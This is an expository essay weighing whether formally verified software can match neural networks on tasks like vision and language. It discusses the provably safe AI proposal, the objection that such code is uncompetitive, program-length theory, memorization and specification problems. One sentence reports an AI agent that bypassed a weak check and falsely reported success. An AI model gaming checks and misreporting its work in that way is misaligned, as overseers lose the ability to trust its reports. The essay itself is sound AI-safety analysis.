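# Whether verified software can match neural networks on tasks with no compact algorithm

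## The proposal to deploy only verified code, and the objection that it cannot compete

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program does what a written requirement demands. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, whereas a proof covers every possible input. Engineers have verified chip designs and a few operating-system kernels this way, but only a tiny fraction of all software, because writing the proofs takes far more labour than writing the programs. By contrast, developers train neural networks on examples instead of writing them, and nobody can tell from the resulting numbers, called weights, how a network reaches its answers.

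*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes making advanced AI safe by using powerful networks to discover algorithms, but deploying only verified software, meaning programs with a machine-checked proof that they meet a stated specification. The main objection is that nobody will use verified code, however safe, if it performs much worse than the networks it would replace. This concern is strongest for vision, language and judgment, because there may be no program for these abilities that is orderly enough to prove anything about.

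### Specification, proof and checker

A formal specification is a precise logical statement of what a program must do. For a routine that sorts a list of numbers, the specification requires that, for every input list, each number in the output is no larger than the one after it, and that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input, each as many times as before. Neither requirement specifies a method, so the programmer may choose any, such as inserting the numbers one at a time into their places in an already sorted list.

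The proof follows the build of the program. It starts with a lemma about the slotting step: put a number in the right place in an ordered list, and the result is an ordered list with that one number added. The rest is induction. The method works for the empty list, and if it works for lists of *n* numbers, the lemma extends it to lists of *n* + 1, hence to lists of any length. A proof checker is a program that reads such an argument in a formal language and confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. This takes no ingenuity, and the checker can be very small. Tegmark and Omohundro point to one for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, that runs to 300 lines of Python. (Not every tool is so spare. Dafny, a programming language with verification built in, hands its proofs to an automatic solver, itself a large program that the user has to trust.)

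The weak point is the specification. If the sorting example lacked its second clause, a program that always returns an empty list could be proved correct. Such gaps occur in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a sample of the formal specifications they had translated between languages and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy, in some cases because the people who wrote them had left out part of what they meant. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of AI agents writing verified security software, describes an encoder that was correct for only one setting of its parameters and a key-derivation routine with transposed parts. Both passed the prover because nobody had specified the property that failed.

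### Who does what

Tegmark and Omohundro divide making verified software into four jobs: discovering the algorithm, setting the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. People traditionally did all four. Machine learning is now better at discovery for many tasks, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that learned translators, image generators and chatbots outperform anything humans know how to code. They propose that people keep setting the specification, with AI helping them notice omissions, and that AI take over the two hard jobs, writing the code and the proof.

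AI may write anything except the checker. A person then has to understand only the specification and a few hundred lines of checking code, not the program or its proof, however long they are. The precaution seems sensible, since *The Prover Is the Judge* describes another case in which an agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.

Hardware would not run any program without a valid proof, under a global industry standard with stricter specifications for riskier systems. Powerful deployed programs would "generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and elsewhere the paper allows an inscrutable system to recommend actions if it supplies a safety proof for each. The closing summary is stricter, because the only artificial general intelligence anyone deploys there is code that carries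 its own proof. The competitiveness objection applies most strongly to this strict version.

Finding a proof means searching through strings of symbols whose number grows exponentially with their length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to make this search manageable by splitting it into smaller ones. Two separate proofs of length *n* require a search through 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, against 2²ⁿ for a single proof twice as long. With *n* at 20, that is about two million candidates against a trillion. This approach suits programs that people write, because programmers split their work into functions with describable jobs. Such a program is a compact algorithm, one short and structured enough for someone to specify and prove its parts separately. The saving disappears when a program can't be divided this way, and much of the dispute is about whether the tasks neural networks are good at can be.

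### Two routes to the code

A language model can write the code directly, much as coding assistants already write ordinary programs. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this with the work of scientists, who have described in symbols how objects fall even though the human brain is as opaque as any neural network. They caution that humans are the only species that does this fairly well, so an AI may need something like human-level general intelligence before it can write out everything it knows. Some researchers think that would be too late for a safety method to start working.

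The alternative is to give a second AI full access to the trained network and have it work out what the weights compute. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside trained networks. In the short talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) presented a toy case he had worked on with Ziming Liu. They trained a network to add binary numbers and used an automated procedure to turn it into Python. A proof in Dafny then established that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. Extracted code is code, produced by either route, that captures what a network has learned.

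Addition, however, is easy to specify. Bursuc and colleagues include it in their benchmark with a specification a few lines long. It defines the value of a string of binary digits as the first digit plus twice the value of the remaining string. If both inputs contain only zeros and ones, the output must too, and its value must equal the sum of theirs. It doesn't mention carrying. Anyone who knows what addition is can write the specification without looking at a network, and can therefore tell whether the extracted program is right. Nobody has a comparably short specification for whether a photograph shows a pedestrian.

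Tegmark also predicted that most of the roughly trillion parameters in a large language model would turn out to store facts rather than algorithms. If so, one could move the facts into a database and prove things about the small part that remains. That would make the problem much easier, but the toy case does not test this prediction, because adding two numbers requires no stored facts.

### The claim that nothing would be lost

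The 2023 paper argues that if verified traditional software replicates what a powerful network does, "we shouldn't expect to suffer a performance hit". A network is differentiable, so one can calculate how a slight change in each weight would change its error, and training can use this to improve the network step by step. A search through all possible Python programs has no such guidance. Once training ends, however, the network is only one of several massively parallel ways of calculating, and traditional software can be similarly efficient. On this view, networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and their inscrutability is a by-product that is not needed to run them. Checking the proofs would not slow the software down either, since an operating system can remember which programs it has already checked.

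Tegmark and Omohundro go further and suggest that verified code may be more efficient than neural networks, citing evidence that networks do worse than older methods at low-dimensional interpolation (estimating a function of a few variables between known points). This is weak support, because mathematicians can describe interpolation completely and had good methods for it before anyone trained a network. The larger difficulty is that the claim covers only software that already replicates the network, and leaves open whether anyone can produce such software in a form that can be verified.

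### The objection

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) rejects the idea of using AI to develop verified software instead of building generally capable AI. He is broadly a fan of developing verified software this way, he said, speaking for himself and not for his employer, and he maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis. One of his objections is "that it's uncompetitive", since he does not expect explicitly written programs to beat machine learning on the tasks that suit it most. He is happy for people to use such programs wherever they do beat it, but he thinks "there will be a residual" of tasks where they don't, and someone still has to deal with the risks there. His other objection is that a trivial loop turns a tool into an agent, which would apply even to tools that competed well.

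The residual tasks, then, are those on which no verifiable program comes close to a neural network. Hatfield-Dodds did not list them in the talk, but he hinted at them in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. That essay defends a related family of proposals in which a verifier checks an AI's outputs against a safety specification and a model of the world. Hatfield-Dodds wrote that this approach suits "well-understood closed domains, excluding e.g. natural language". If extracted code has the same limit, the set of residual tasks is enormous.

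He offered all this as a judgment, in a talk of a few minutes and without experiments, so it carries about as much weight as the claim it opposes. He also set a higher standard than the proposal needs. Verified code can perform somewhat worse than a network, as long as its users will accept the loss in return for the proof. The loss they will accept will differ between a chatbot and a railway signal.

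In *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk under the same title, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the extractable share of a network's knowledge grows with its intelligence. If true, this would answer the objection, though he did not present it as a reply to Hatfield-Dodds. Cats cannot code, people can write out a modest fraction of what they know, and a system close to superintelligence should be very good at writing out what it knows. Only attempts to extract programs from trained networks can test this prediction.

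### What "match" can mean

The question of whether verified code can match a neural network combines at least four questions: whether a program that performs as well exists, whether anyone can find it, whether anyone can prove something useful about it, and whether the result is worth the resources required. People on both sides conflate these questions.

Ordinary code can easily match a trained neural network's performance. The network is a finite list of multiplications, additions and simple functions, so a programmer can copy it line by line into C, with the weights as a long table of constants. The copy performs as well as the original, apart from rounding differences. Equal performance therefore doesn't help a safety proposal unless the copy is also easier to reason about.

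In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading automatic verifiers on 912 problems. Each problem was a self-contained C file with a property they had already established to be true or false, and the files ranged from single functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the right verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer of a network at a time. The tools have improved over the years, though unevenly. But the model that Hatfield-Dodds calls "very small" has a few billion parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as the largest network in this benchmark.

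Even a single function can behave unexpectedly on a computer. With exact numbers, SoftSign, which divides a number *x* by |*x*| + 1, never decreases as *x* grows, as school algebra shows. In the 32-bit arithmetic that computers use, it can decrease. An input of 15 gives 0.9375, while an input of about 15.000003 gives roughly 0.93749994.

Tools built specially for neural networks can verify much larger ones, with more than a million neurons for certain properties, but Manino and colleagues note that rounding errors can invalidate many of these tools' proofs, because they assume exact real-number arithmetic. The properties are also modest. The best known, robustness, means that every input within a small distance of a given one receives the same label. A network that labels a picture of a stop sign a tree, and does the same for every slightly altered version, is provably robust for that picture.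 Robustness is a partial property, meaning that it can be proved of a program without showing that the program does its task correctly. So the dispute is over code that performs about as well as the network and about which people can prove more than they can about the weights.

Tegmark's conjecture is about finding such code, which is a separate matter from whether it exists. He cites progress in vericoding, in which an AI writes both a program and a proof that it meets a specification supplied by a human. Success rates range from 27% to 82%, depending on the language. Because these trials start with a specification, they provide evidence about writing code and proofs, but little evidence about tasks that nobody has managed to specify.

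The usefulness of a proof depends on the specification the code is proved to meet. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that no formal version of "don't harm humans" exists yet, and recommend starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as denying computer access to anyone without valid credentials. Companies now working on AI for software verification face the same limit. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that several start-ups, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, hope to verify the world's software in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and that someone must first specify how each application should behave.

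The two sides judge the proposal by different standards. Hatfield-Dodds asks whether verified code would outperform machine learning. Tegmark and Omohundro ask what human survival is worth, mention sums of $1 trillion and $50 trillion, and would legally require makers of powerful hardware to run only proven code. Under such a law, verified code could prevail even if it were not competitive. But the more useful work it cannot do, the harder the law would be to pass and keep, so the amount of that work matters by either standard. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked for the figure that would help most here, which is the fraction of economically valuable work that such AI could do if it were limited to tasks where people can formally verify the answers.

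## Theory: how long a program must be to do what a network does

The competitiveness objection assumes that tasks such as recognising a dog have no compact algorithm. Theorists know far more about the length of programs than about their structure. The standard measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), the number of bits in the shortest program that prints the string x and then halts. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny K because a short loop can print it, while a record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K close to a million. Switching programming languages changes K by at most a fixed constant, roughly the length of a translator between the two languages.

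The definition for tasks must be looser, because a useful program may label some photographs differently from the network it replaces. The program length of a task is the number of bits in the shortest program, including any data tables, that performs the task with at least a given accuracy. Requiring higher accuracy can increase this length but never reduce it.

A limit on running time can also lengthen the program, which may have to store results that it could otherwise compute when needed. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) consider all programs that finish within a set number of steps. They pick the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)], which is its length plus the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions about the data X. They call this program's length epiplexity, and use it to measure how much structure can be extracted from the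 data within a given computing budget.

### Why "no compact algorithm" is a conjecture

We can show that a task has a short program by finding one, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every short program. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that this is almost never possible. For any formal system of mathematics, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove that K exceeds L for any particular string.

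Suppose a system could prove such lower bounds on program length without limit. A short program could then go through all valid proofs in order until it found one showing that some string needs more than a billion bits, and print that string. But that program would be only a few thousand bits long, which contradicts the proof. The same reasoning applies to any task that can be written as a finite list of inputs and right answers. Finzi and colleagues note that the limit, L, is often no more than a few thousand bits, or a few sentences of plain text, whereas the largest AI models take up terabytes.

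A time limit removes this obstacle in principle, since one could run every shorter program up to the limit and check that it fails. But there are about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs of 1,000 bits, which is far too many to run. The claim that no compact algorithm can recognize dogs is therefore a conjecture, and so is the claim that one can. Decades of failed attempts are some evidence that none exists, but the people who failed were looking for programs that a person could think of and write.

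### Facts, tables and lookup

A counting argument gives a firmer result for large collections of unrelated facts. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but at most 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs that are at least c bits shorter. The chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter can produce a randomly chosen string is therefore less than one in a million. Nearly every string is incompressible, although by Chaitin's theorem, no one can prove this of a particular long string.

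A million unrelated facts of 40 bits each take up 40 million bits, or 5 MB. Any program that reproduces them all will almost certainly be at least about that long, whether it is a neural network or a Python script with a data file. Allowing errors reduces the length only a little, since a program that gets 90% of the facts right still needs about 4.4 MB. Real facts often take fewer than 40 bits, because only some answers are plausible. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the founding year of an institution at about 9 bits, enough to pick out one of some 500 plausible years.

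A program that uses a table like this can still be verified. If the entries are in alphabetical order, a routine can find one by repeatedly halving the range it has to search. A short proof shows that the routine returns the value stored beside the requested name, or reports that the name is missing. The proof is the same for a hundred entries as for a billion. It doesn't show that the entries are true, however. If the table has the wrong founding year for a university, the routine will return the wrong year and still meet its specification.

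Neural networks don't store facts more compactly than tables either. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares measurements for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. In one study, transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter for random data. At 2 bits per parameter, the million facts would need 20 million parameters. Stored at 16 bits each, those parameters would take up 40 MB, eight times the size of the plain table.

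Li's test of factual recall bears on Tegmark's prediction that most of a large model's parameters hold facts, which one could move into a database. Li put 1,400 obscure factual questions to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation between models. The release date made almost no difference. By one widely cited estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability on reasoning tests halves every three and a half months. Had factual recall followed that trend, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month between late 2023 and mid-2026. They rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

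Some of the relation with size comes from how Li chose the questions, since he dropped those that a smaller reference model answered and a larger one missed. This selection is a weaker explanation for the missing trend over time, which suggests that procedures get shorter as methods improve while facts do not. The plan to separate facts from procedures depends on roughly this difference. The missing trend does not show what share of the parameters holds facts, or that anyone can remove the facts without damaging the rest.

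### What the memorization theorems prove

A list of founding years is an extreme case, because no entry helps to predict another. Images have much in common with other images, and sentences with other sentences, so the lookup argument does not carry over to them directly. Two theorems show how far a learner may still have to store individual cases for such tasks.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class of images as a mixture of subpopulations, such as birds of one species seen close up or in flight. He assumes their frequencies have a long tail, so rare subpopulations together make up a substantial share of the data. The learner is not told beforehand which ones are rare, and it cannot predict the label well for many of them until it has an example.

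In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will then appear exactly once. A single example may come from a subpopulation so rare that it hardly matters, or from one that makes up about 1/n of all future cases, and one sighting is not enough to tell which. A learner that ignores all such examples loses the useful ones along with the useless. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the learner fails to fit).

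Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. If α is a subpopulation's frequency, then τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹].

His numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. With ten equally common classes, fitting none of these examples adds about 7 percentage points to an unavoidable error of about 15%.

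That is a real loss, but the theorem concerns labels, which take little space. About 8,500 examples appear once, and each needs 3.3 bits to specify one of ten labels, for a total of about 3.5 KB. Recognising a new member of the same subpopulation may take far more space, but Feldman's basic model leaves this out because it treats each subpopulation as a single point.

*When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) addresses how much information a learner must store. In one of its tasks, the data are strings of d bits that fall into clusters. All members of a cluster share the same bits at certain positions, and the rest of their bits are random. The learner has to identify which cluster a new string belongs to. If the training data include only one member of a cluster, the learner cannot tell the shared positions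 from the random ones, so it has to keep information about nearly all d bits.

Brown and colleagues prove that for such tasks, any learner that comes within a small constant of the lowest achievable error must produce a model containing on the order of nd bits about its n training examples. Much of this information is useless for the task. The result holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model, including hand-written code. The proof assumes that the clusters are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption.

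Neither theorem, however, gives a lower bound on program length. Both concern a learner that has only n examples. Brown and colleagues point out that a learner that already knew how the data arose could ignore the examples and write down the best classifier. For some of their tasks, a model with error within ε of the optimum needs only about n · log(n/ε) · log d bits. Ignoring constant factors, that is half a megabyte instead of 1.25 GB for 10,000 examples of a million bits each and ε at 0.01. The required size falls gradually as the learner gets more data. A later paper, *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025), also ties the need for memorization to cases with a single relevant example.

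This helps the proposal somewhat. A network may be large partly because it had to store details whose relevance could not be determined from its training data. An AI with more data or a better theory might find a far shorter program for the same task. Long tails limit this benefit, because more data also brings in new rare cases, some of which again appear only once.

Real data may not fit these assumptions closely. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that experiments on image classification and language have supported Feldman's account, but that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings extend to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare examples it has memorized to handle new cases. If so, moving those examples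 into a database would require code to combine them as well as look them up.

### Many small skills with a power law

A task may consist of very many small skills, each useful in only some cases, which would place it between a single rule and a table of unrelated facts. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu, Tegmark and colleagues, 2023) proposes this to explain why errors fall so regularly as networks get larger. It assumes that prediction depends on discrete units of knowledge or skill, which a network either has or lacks, that the network learns the most useful units first, and that their frequencies of use follow a power law.

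In the model, the k-th skill is needed in a share of cases proportional to k⁻⁽ᵃ⁺¹⁾, for some positive number a. A network with the first n skills still fails wherever a later skill is needed, so its avoidable error is proportional to the sum of k⁻⁽ᵃ⁺¹⁾ over all k greater than n. An integral approximates that sum as n⁻ᵃ/a, so the avoidable error is proportional to n⁻ᵃ, and halving it takes 2^(1/a) times as many skills.

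When someone writes the skills out as rules, the number of rules needed to reduce the error depends heavily on a. If a is 0.5, halving the error takes 4 times as many rules. If a is 0.1, it takes 1,024 times as many, so a program that starts with 1,000 rules needs about a million to halve its error once and about a billion to halve it twice.

Language seems to be among the tasks where reducing error takes the most additional rules. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for a family of language models of increasing size, close to an earlier estimate of 0.076. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, these exponents imply that halving the error requires roughly 4,200 or 9,100 times as many rules. Both figures are probably too high, because the fit was to the total error, including whatever part no model can remove. Subtracting that part would make the rest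 fall faster.

The model is also far from established. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that it predicts well how error falls with network size, but usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. Researchers still build on it, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends it to cases where text is scarce, reasoning that repeating the same text does not supply new rare skills.

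A long list of rules need not be hard to verify, as an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues used to test their idea shows. Each input contains a label for one of 500 subtasks, followed by 100 bits. The right answer is whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even, and the positions differ between subtasks. As the networks grew, they mastered more subtasks, mostly suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while their average error fell smoothly. The largest network had about 300,000 weights. Written as code, the whole task is a table of 500 triples, about 1.1 KB in size, and one short routine that looks up the right triple and adds up three bits. The specification is just as short, and a student could prove the routine correct.

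### Networks compress well

A network's size is a poor guide to the length of the program it has learned. Engineers routinely shrink networks by quantization, which rounds each weight to fewer bits. The best methods reduce weights from the usual 16 or 32 bits to 4 or fewer with only a minor loss, according to *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026). Studies disagree about how low the precision can go. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) cites some that found little or no loss at very low precision when training allows for the rounding, and others that found substantial losses below 6 bits.

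Qiu and colleagues compress the training process instead of the weights. At each step, a "student" network generates numbered batches of candidate training data from its own predictions. A "teacher" network trained on real data determines which batch the student should learn from, and the compressed file needs to contain only that batch's number. Anyone with the same starting network and source of pseudorandom numbers can regenerate each chosen batch in turn and train the student on it. When the two networks nearly agree, one of the first batches is usually suitable, so its number takes few bits to store.

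For language models with the usual balance between size and training data, the result is close to 1 bit per parameter, or about 125 MB for a model with a billion parameters. Larger networks were more compressible, and the code needed to reach a given error shrank even as the number of parameters grew a hundredfold. Models trained on text needed longer codes than models trained on images, so language models seem to learn more structure, although the images in this comparison were tiny.

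These figures are upper bounds, and the true program length may be much lower, partly because the code includes whatever the student learned early and later forgot. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) offers some independent support for measuring networks through their training. It proves that an older, cruder estimate, roughly the area under the training curve above its final level, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, relative to the weights that the training procedure tends to produce.

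So parameter counts cannot support the competitiveness objection. But this kind of compression does little to help a verifier. Using the 125 MB file requires rerunning the training, which takes about as much compute as usual and produces a full-sized network that is as hard to read as any other.

### The genome argument

The human genome has about 3 billion letters drawn from an alphabet of four, or about 750 MB of data, and only part of it concerns the brain. The genome is enough to grow a person who can see and talk, so one might conclude that a program for seeing and talking doesn't need to be any longer than that.

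Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't give us a compact algorithm, since 750 MB is six times the size of the compressed language model above. A short learning procedure also doesn't imply a short learned program. A newborn has the complete genome but speaks no English. The genome accounts for the growth of a brain that can learn, and the rest comes from years of experience. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. The genome's size is evidence about this length when x is an adult's abilities and y is the adult's experience. Without that experience as input, the program could be far longer.

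AlphaZero is a better example for the argument, because it needed no outside experience. It reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules and a learning algorithm, which are both simple to describe. Finzi and colleagues observe that the resulting weights still take up megabytes. Strictly, their K is small, since a short program could repeat the training and then play. But that program would need thousands of hours on specialised chips before its first move. A program that has to move promptly must already contain the results of that training, and the shortest such program known is much longer than the rules of chess.

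Finzi and colleagues produced the same effect on a small scale with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. Each such rule can be written in eight bits. Under rule 54, patterns form, travel and collide. Networks that had to predict the row many steps ahead, without working through the steps in between, learned longer programs as their compute increased, apparently by learning more of the patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of compute, a network that did work through the intermediate steps became the better choice, and the program length dropped sharply, probably because this network had found the 8-bit rule.

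That drop is the best support in this literature for hoping that a short program can replace a long one. Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon, and they expect more computing to reveal more structure to learn in natural data. They have not proved this, but it is consistent with larger models continuing to improve on text.

Verifying the learning procedure instead would be feasible, because the central loop of a training program is short. The proof would show that each step adjusts the weights as specified, but it would show almost nothing about how the finished network will behave, which depends on the data and on everything that happens during training.

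### Code in bulk

AI can write far more rules than people have had time to write. In the power-law model, how much this helps with a task again depends on the exponent a. With a thousand times as many rules, the avoidable error falls by a factor of about 32 if a is 0.5, but only by a factor of 2 if a is 0.1.

The AI also has to find out what the rules are. In the model, a skill has to appear in the training data a certain number of times before a learner can acquire it, so learning rarer skills takes more data. When a is 0.1, learning 1,024 times as many skills takes 2,048 times as much data. An AI can avoid this step by writing out what a trained network has already learned. Its output would then be about as long as the network's own program, perhaps hundreds of megabytes or several gigabytes for a large model, which would fit on any laptop.

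### Length is not the obstacle to proof

A proof about a long program can be short if the program repeats one pattern, as a lookup table does. It can also be split into many short proofs, one for each part of the program, as Tegmark and Omohundro expect. A million independent rules would then need a million small proofs, which would be tedious to write by hand but manageable for a machine.

Verification becomes difficult when the rules affect one another. A thousand rules form about 500,000 pairs that might interfere, and a million rules form about 500 billion, not counting larger groups. There is some hope in Michaud and colleagues' hypothesis that networks break down into separate skills. But they also found that predictions of most words, or pieces of words, improved at several different network sizes, which suggests that most predictions draw on many skills at once. A proof can set limits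 on each skill's contribution separately if the contributions simply add up, but it has to deal with combinations of skills if the effect of one depends on which others are active.

Searching for the shortest program could even make verification harder. Any substantial regularity in a program can be used to shorten it, so the shortest program looks like a string of coin flips. Programs that are easy to prove things about use extra bits to keep their parts separate and their conventions consistent. A gigabyte of independent rules would be a better candidate for proof than a 125 MB record of a training run.

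## Theory: what could be proved when nobody can write down the task

A proof needs a specification to check an AI's rules against, however neatly the AI arranges them. The two-clause specification for sorting is shorter than a simple sorting program, and far shorter than a heavily tuned library routine of several hundred lines. A specification can also be much harder to meet than to write. The one for perfect chess takes up a few pages and consists of the rules of the game plus the requirement never to turn a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one, but nobody has a program that meets it and runs in a reasonable time.

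A specification never has to be much longer than the program, because any program can serve as its own specification. The requirement is then that the output be whatever the program returns, which is useless as a check because the program meets it by definition. People can understand a useful specification, such as those for sorting and addition, without reading the program, and there seems to be no such specification for recognising a dog.

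### The dog example

In an online discussion of Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, one commenter asked how anyone would define the function that takes a colour image of 1024 by 1024 pixels and returns the probability that it shows what you consider a dog. Such an image is about 3.1 million numbers from 0 to 255. The number of possible images has about 7.6 million digits, so nobody can list the right answers. Defining a dog by its muzzle, tail and four legs leaves the same problem, because "muzzle" then needs a definition in pixels. The commenter thought one could specify some simpler things as three-dimensional shapes and project them onto the image, but doubted this would help much with dogs. The best definition available today is the function a network computes after training on labelled pictures, which would fill thousands of pages if written out.

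Suppose we adopt that definition, and an AI writes orderly code with a proof that it gives the same answer as the network for every image. Anyone who trusts the code is trusting the network. If the network labels a certain wolf a dog, the code has to do the same, and a program that got the wolf right would fail verification. The exercise might still be worthwhile, because people could look for mistakes in the code more easily than in the weights, though they would be relying on their own reading rather than on the proof.

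Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) use a neural network as part of the specification in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Their example is a car that has to slow down when a stop sign appears. A definition in pixels would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign, and they point out that anyone who had such a definition could build the detector from it without machine learning. They instead train a second network, *g*, to recognise stop signs, and try to prove that for every image *x*, if *g*(*x*) is "yes", then the driving network's output, *f*(*x*), is "decelerate".

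They recommend training *g* on different data from *f*, preferably with a different architecture, and suggest that regulators could supply such networks as references. A successful proof rules out every case in which *g* detects a sign and the car does not brake. If *g* misses a sign because it is half hidden by snow, the proof doesn't cover that case. How much safety this adds therefore depends on how often the two networks miss the same signs, which has to be measured by experiment.

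### Properties that apply to any program

Omohundro replied in the same discussion that many useful specifications are simple and reusable. Whatever its task, a program should stay within its own memory, avoid infinite loops and keep private information private. These properties describe only part of what a program should do, and they differ in how much they favour code over networks.

Proving memory safety means showing that whenever the program reads or writes entry *i* of a list with *n* entries, *i* is at least 0 and less than *n*. This prevents a large class of attacks in which an intruder supplies input that makes the program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. But the line-by-line copy of a network in C meets this requirement easily, and never loops forever, because its loops run a fixed number of times over tables of fixed size. Code with a million interacting rules would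 probably be harder to prove memory-safe than the network it replaced.

It is even easier to prove that an output stays within fixed limits. The last line of a program can replace any value above the upper limit with that limit, and any value below the lower limit with the lower one. The proof then depends only on that line, even if a neural network computed the value. With such a line, an insulin pump could never deliver more than a set amount per hour, but it could still deliver the wrong dose within the limits.

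Explicit code has an advantage for proving privacy. The usual formal definition requires that output(*p*, *s*) = output(*p*, *s*′) for any public input *p* and any two versions *s* and *s*′ of the private data, so nobody can learn anything about the private data from the output. When the private records are in a database, a proof can show that every route by which the code reaches a record passes a permission check. A network that memorized the records during training doesn't store them separately, so a permission check can't guard them individually.

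But this requirement is too strict for many useful programs. Even a login page violates it, because its response depends on the stored password. An assistant that arranges meetings has to reveal something about its owner's diary. Someone must then specify which disclosures are acceptable, which is often a matter of judgment.

Researchers have also looked for partial properties of perception itself. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) calls a pedestrian detector safe if the box it predicts strictly contains the box a person drew around the pedestrian. This definition is precise, but it applies only to images that someone has already labelled, and a detector that drew its box around the whole image every time would almost always satisfy it. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers invariants, which are changes to an image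 that should leave the answer the same. Adding snow to a street scene, for example, should not change whether it contains a pedestrian. But somebody has to define what adding snow means, and the paper suggests using a generative network for this, so part of the specification is again something that nobody can read.

### Specifying the whole system

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, accept that formally specifying a component such as an object recogniser is hard and perhaps impossible. Their advice is that "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem!" They would specify the behaviour of the whole car and leave its vision unspecified. One such requirement is that the car, while moving, keeps at least a minimum distance from every other object. This mentions neither pixels nor pedestrians. (A car that never moves also satisfies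 it, so a second requirement would have to make the car useful.)

The difficulty is then in modeling the system's surroundings. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its surroundings and the property to prove. A device driver's surroundings consist of a few well-defined signals, but for a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues write, it may be impossible even to list all the relevant variables. The standard remedy is to let the surroundings behave in any way within broad limits. But if pedestrians are modeled this way, one of them can always step out too late for any car to stop, and the verifier reports endless failures that are of no use to engineers. Seshia and colleagues propose finding assumptions about the surroundings that are sufficient for safety and that the car can monitor as it drives.

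A simple braking rule shows what this achieves. A car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *a*, so its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, ignoring reaction time. It must stop at least a distance *d* from the obstacle. Suppose its vision system's estimate of the gap, *ĝ*, is off by at most *e*, and the controller brakes as soon as *ĝ* − *e* falls to *d* + *v*²/2*a*. The true gap is never less than *ĝ* − *e*, so it is at least *d* + *v*²/2*a* when braking starts and at least *d* when the car stops. At 15 metres per second, with braking at 6 metres per second squared, a minimum distance of 2 metres and an error of up to 3 metres, the car has to brake when the estimate reaches 23.75 metres.

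That proof is complete and takes a few lines, but it assumes that the estimate is never off by more than 3 metres. Researchers call this kind of assumption a perception contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes it as a bound on the vision system's output, given the true state of the world, that is tight enough to keep the whole system safe. The paper uses such contracts to correct the output of vision networks that have no error specification of their own. In the braking example, the contract reduces everything that can't be proved about vision to one claim, the 3-metre bound, which engineers can test by measurement. That claim is still empirical, and it fails badly when the network misses the obstacle altogether.

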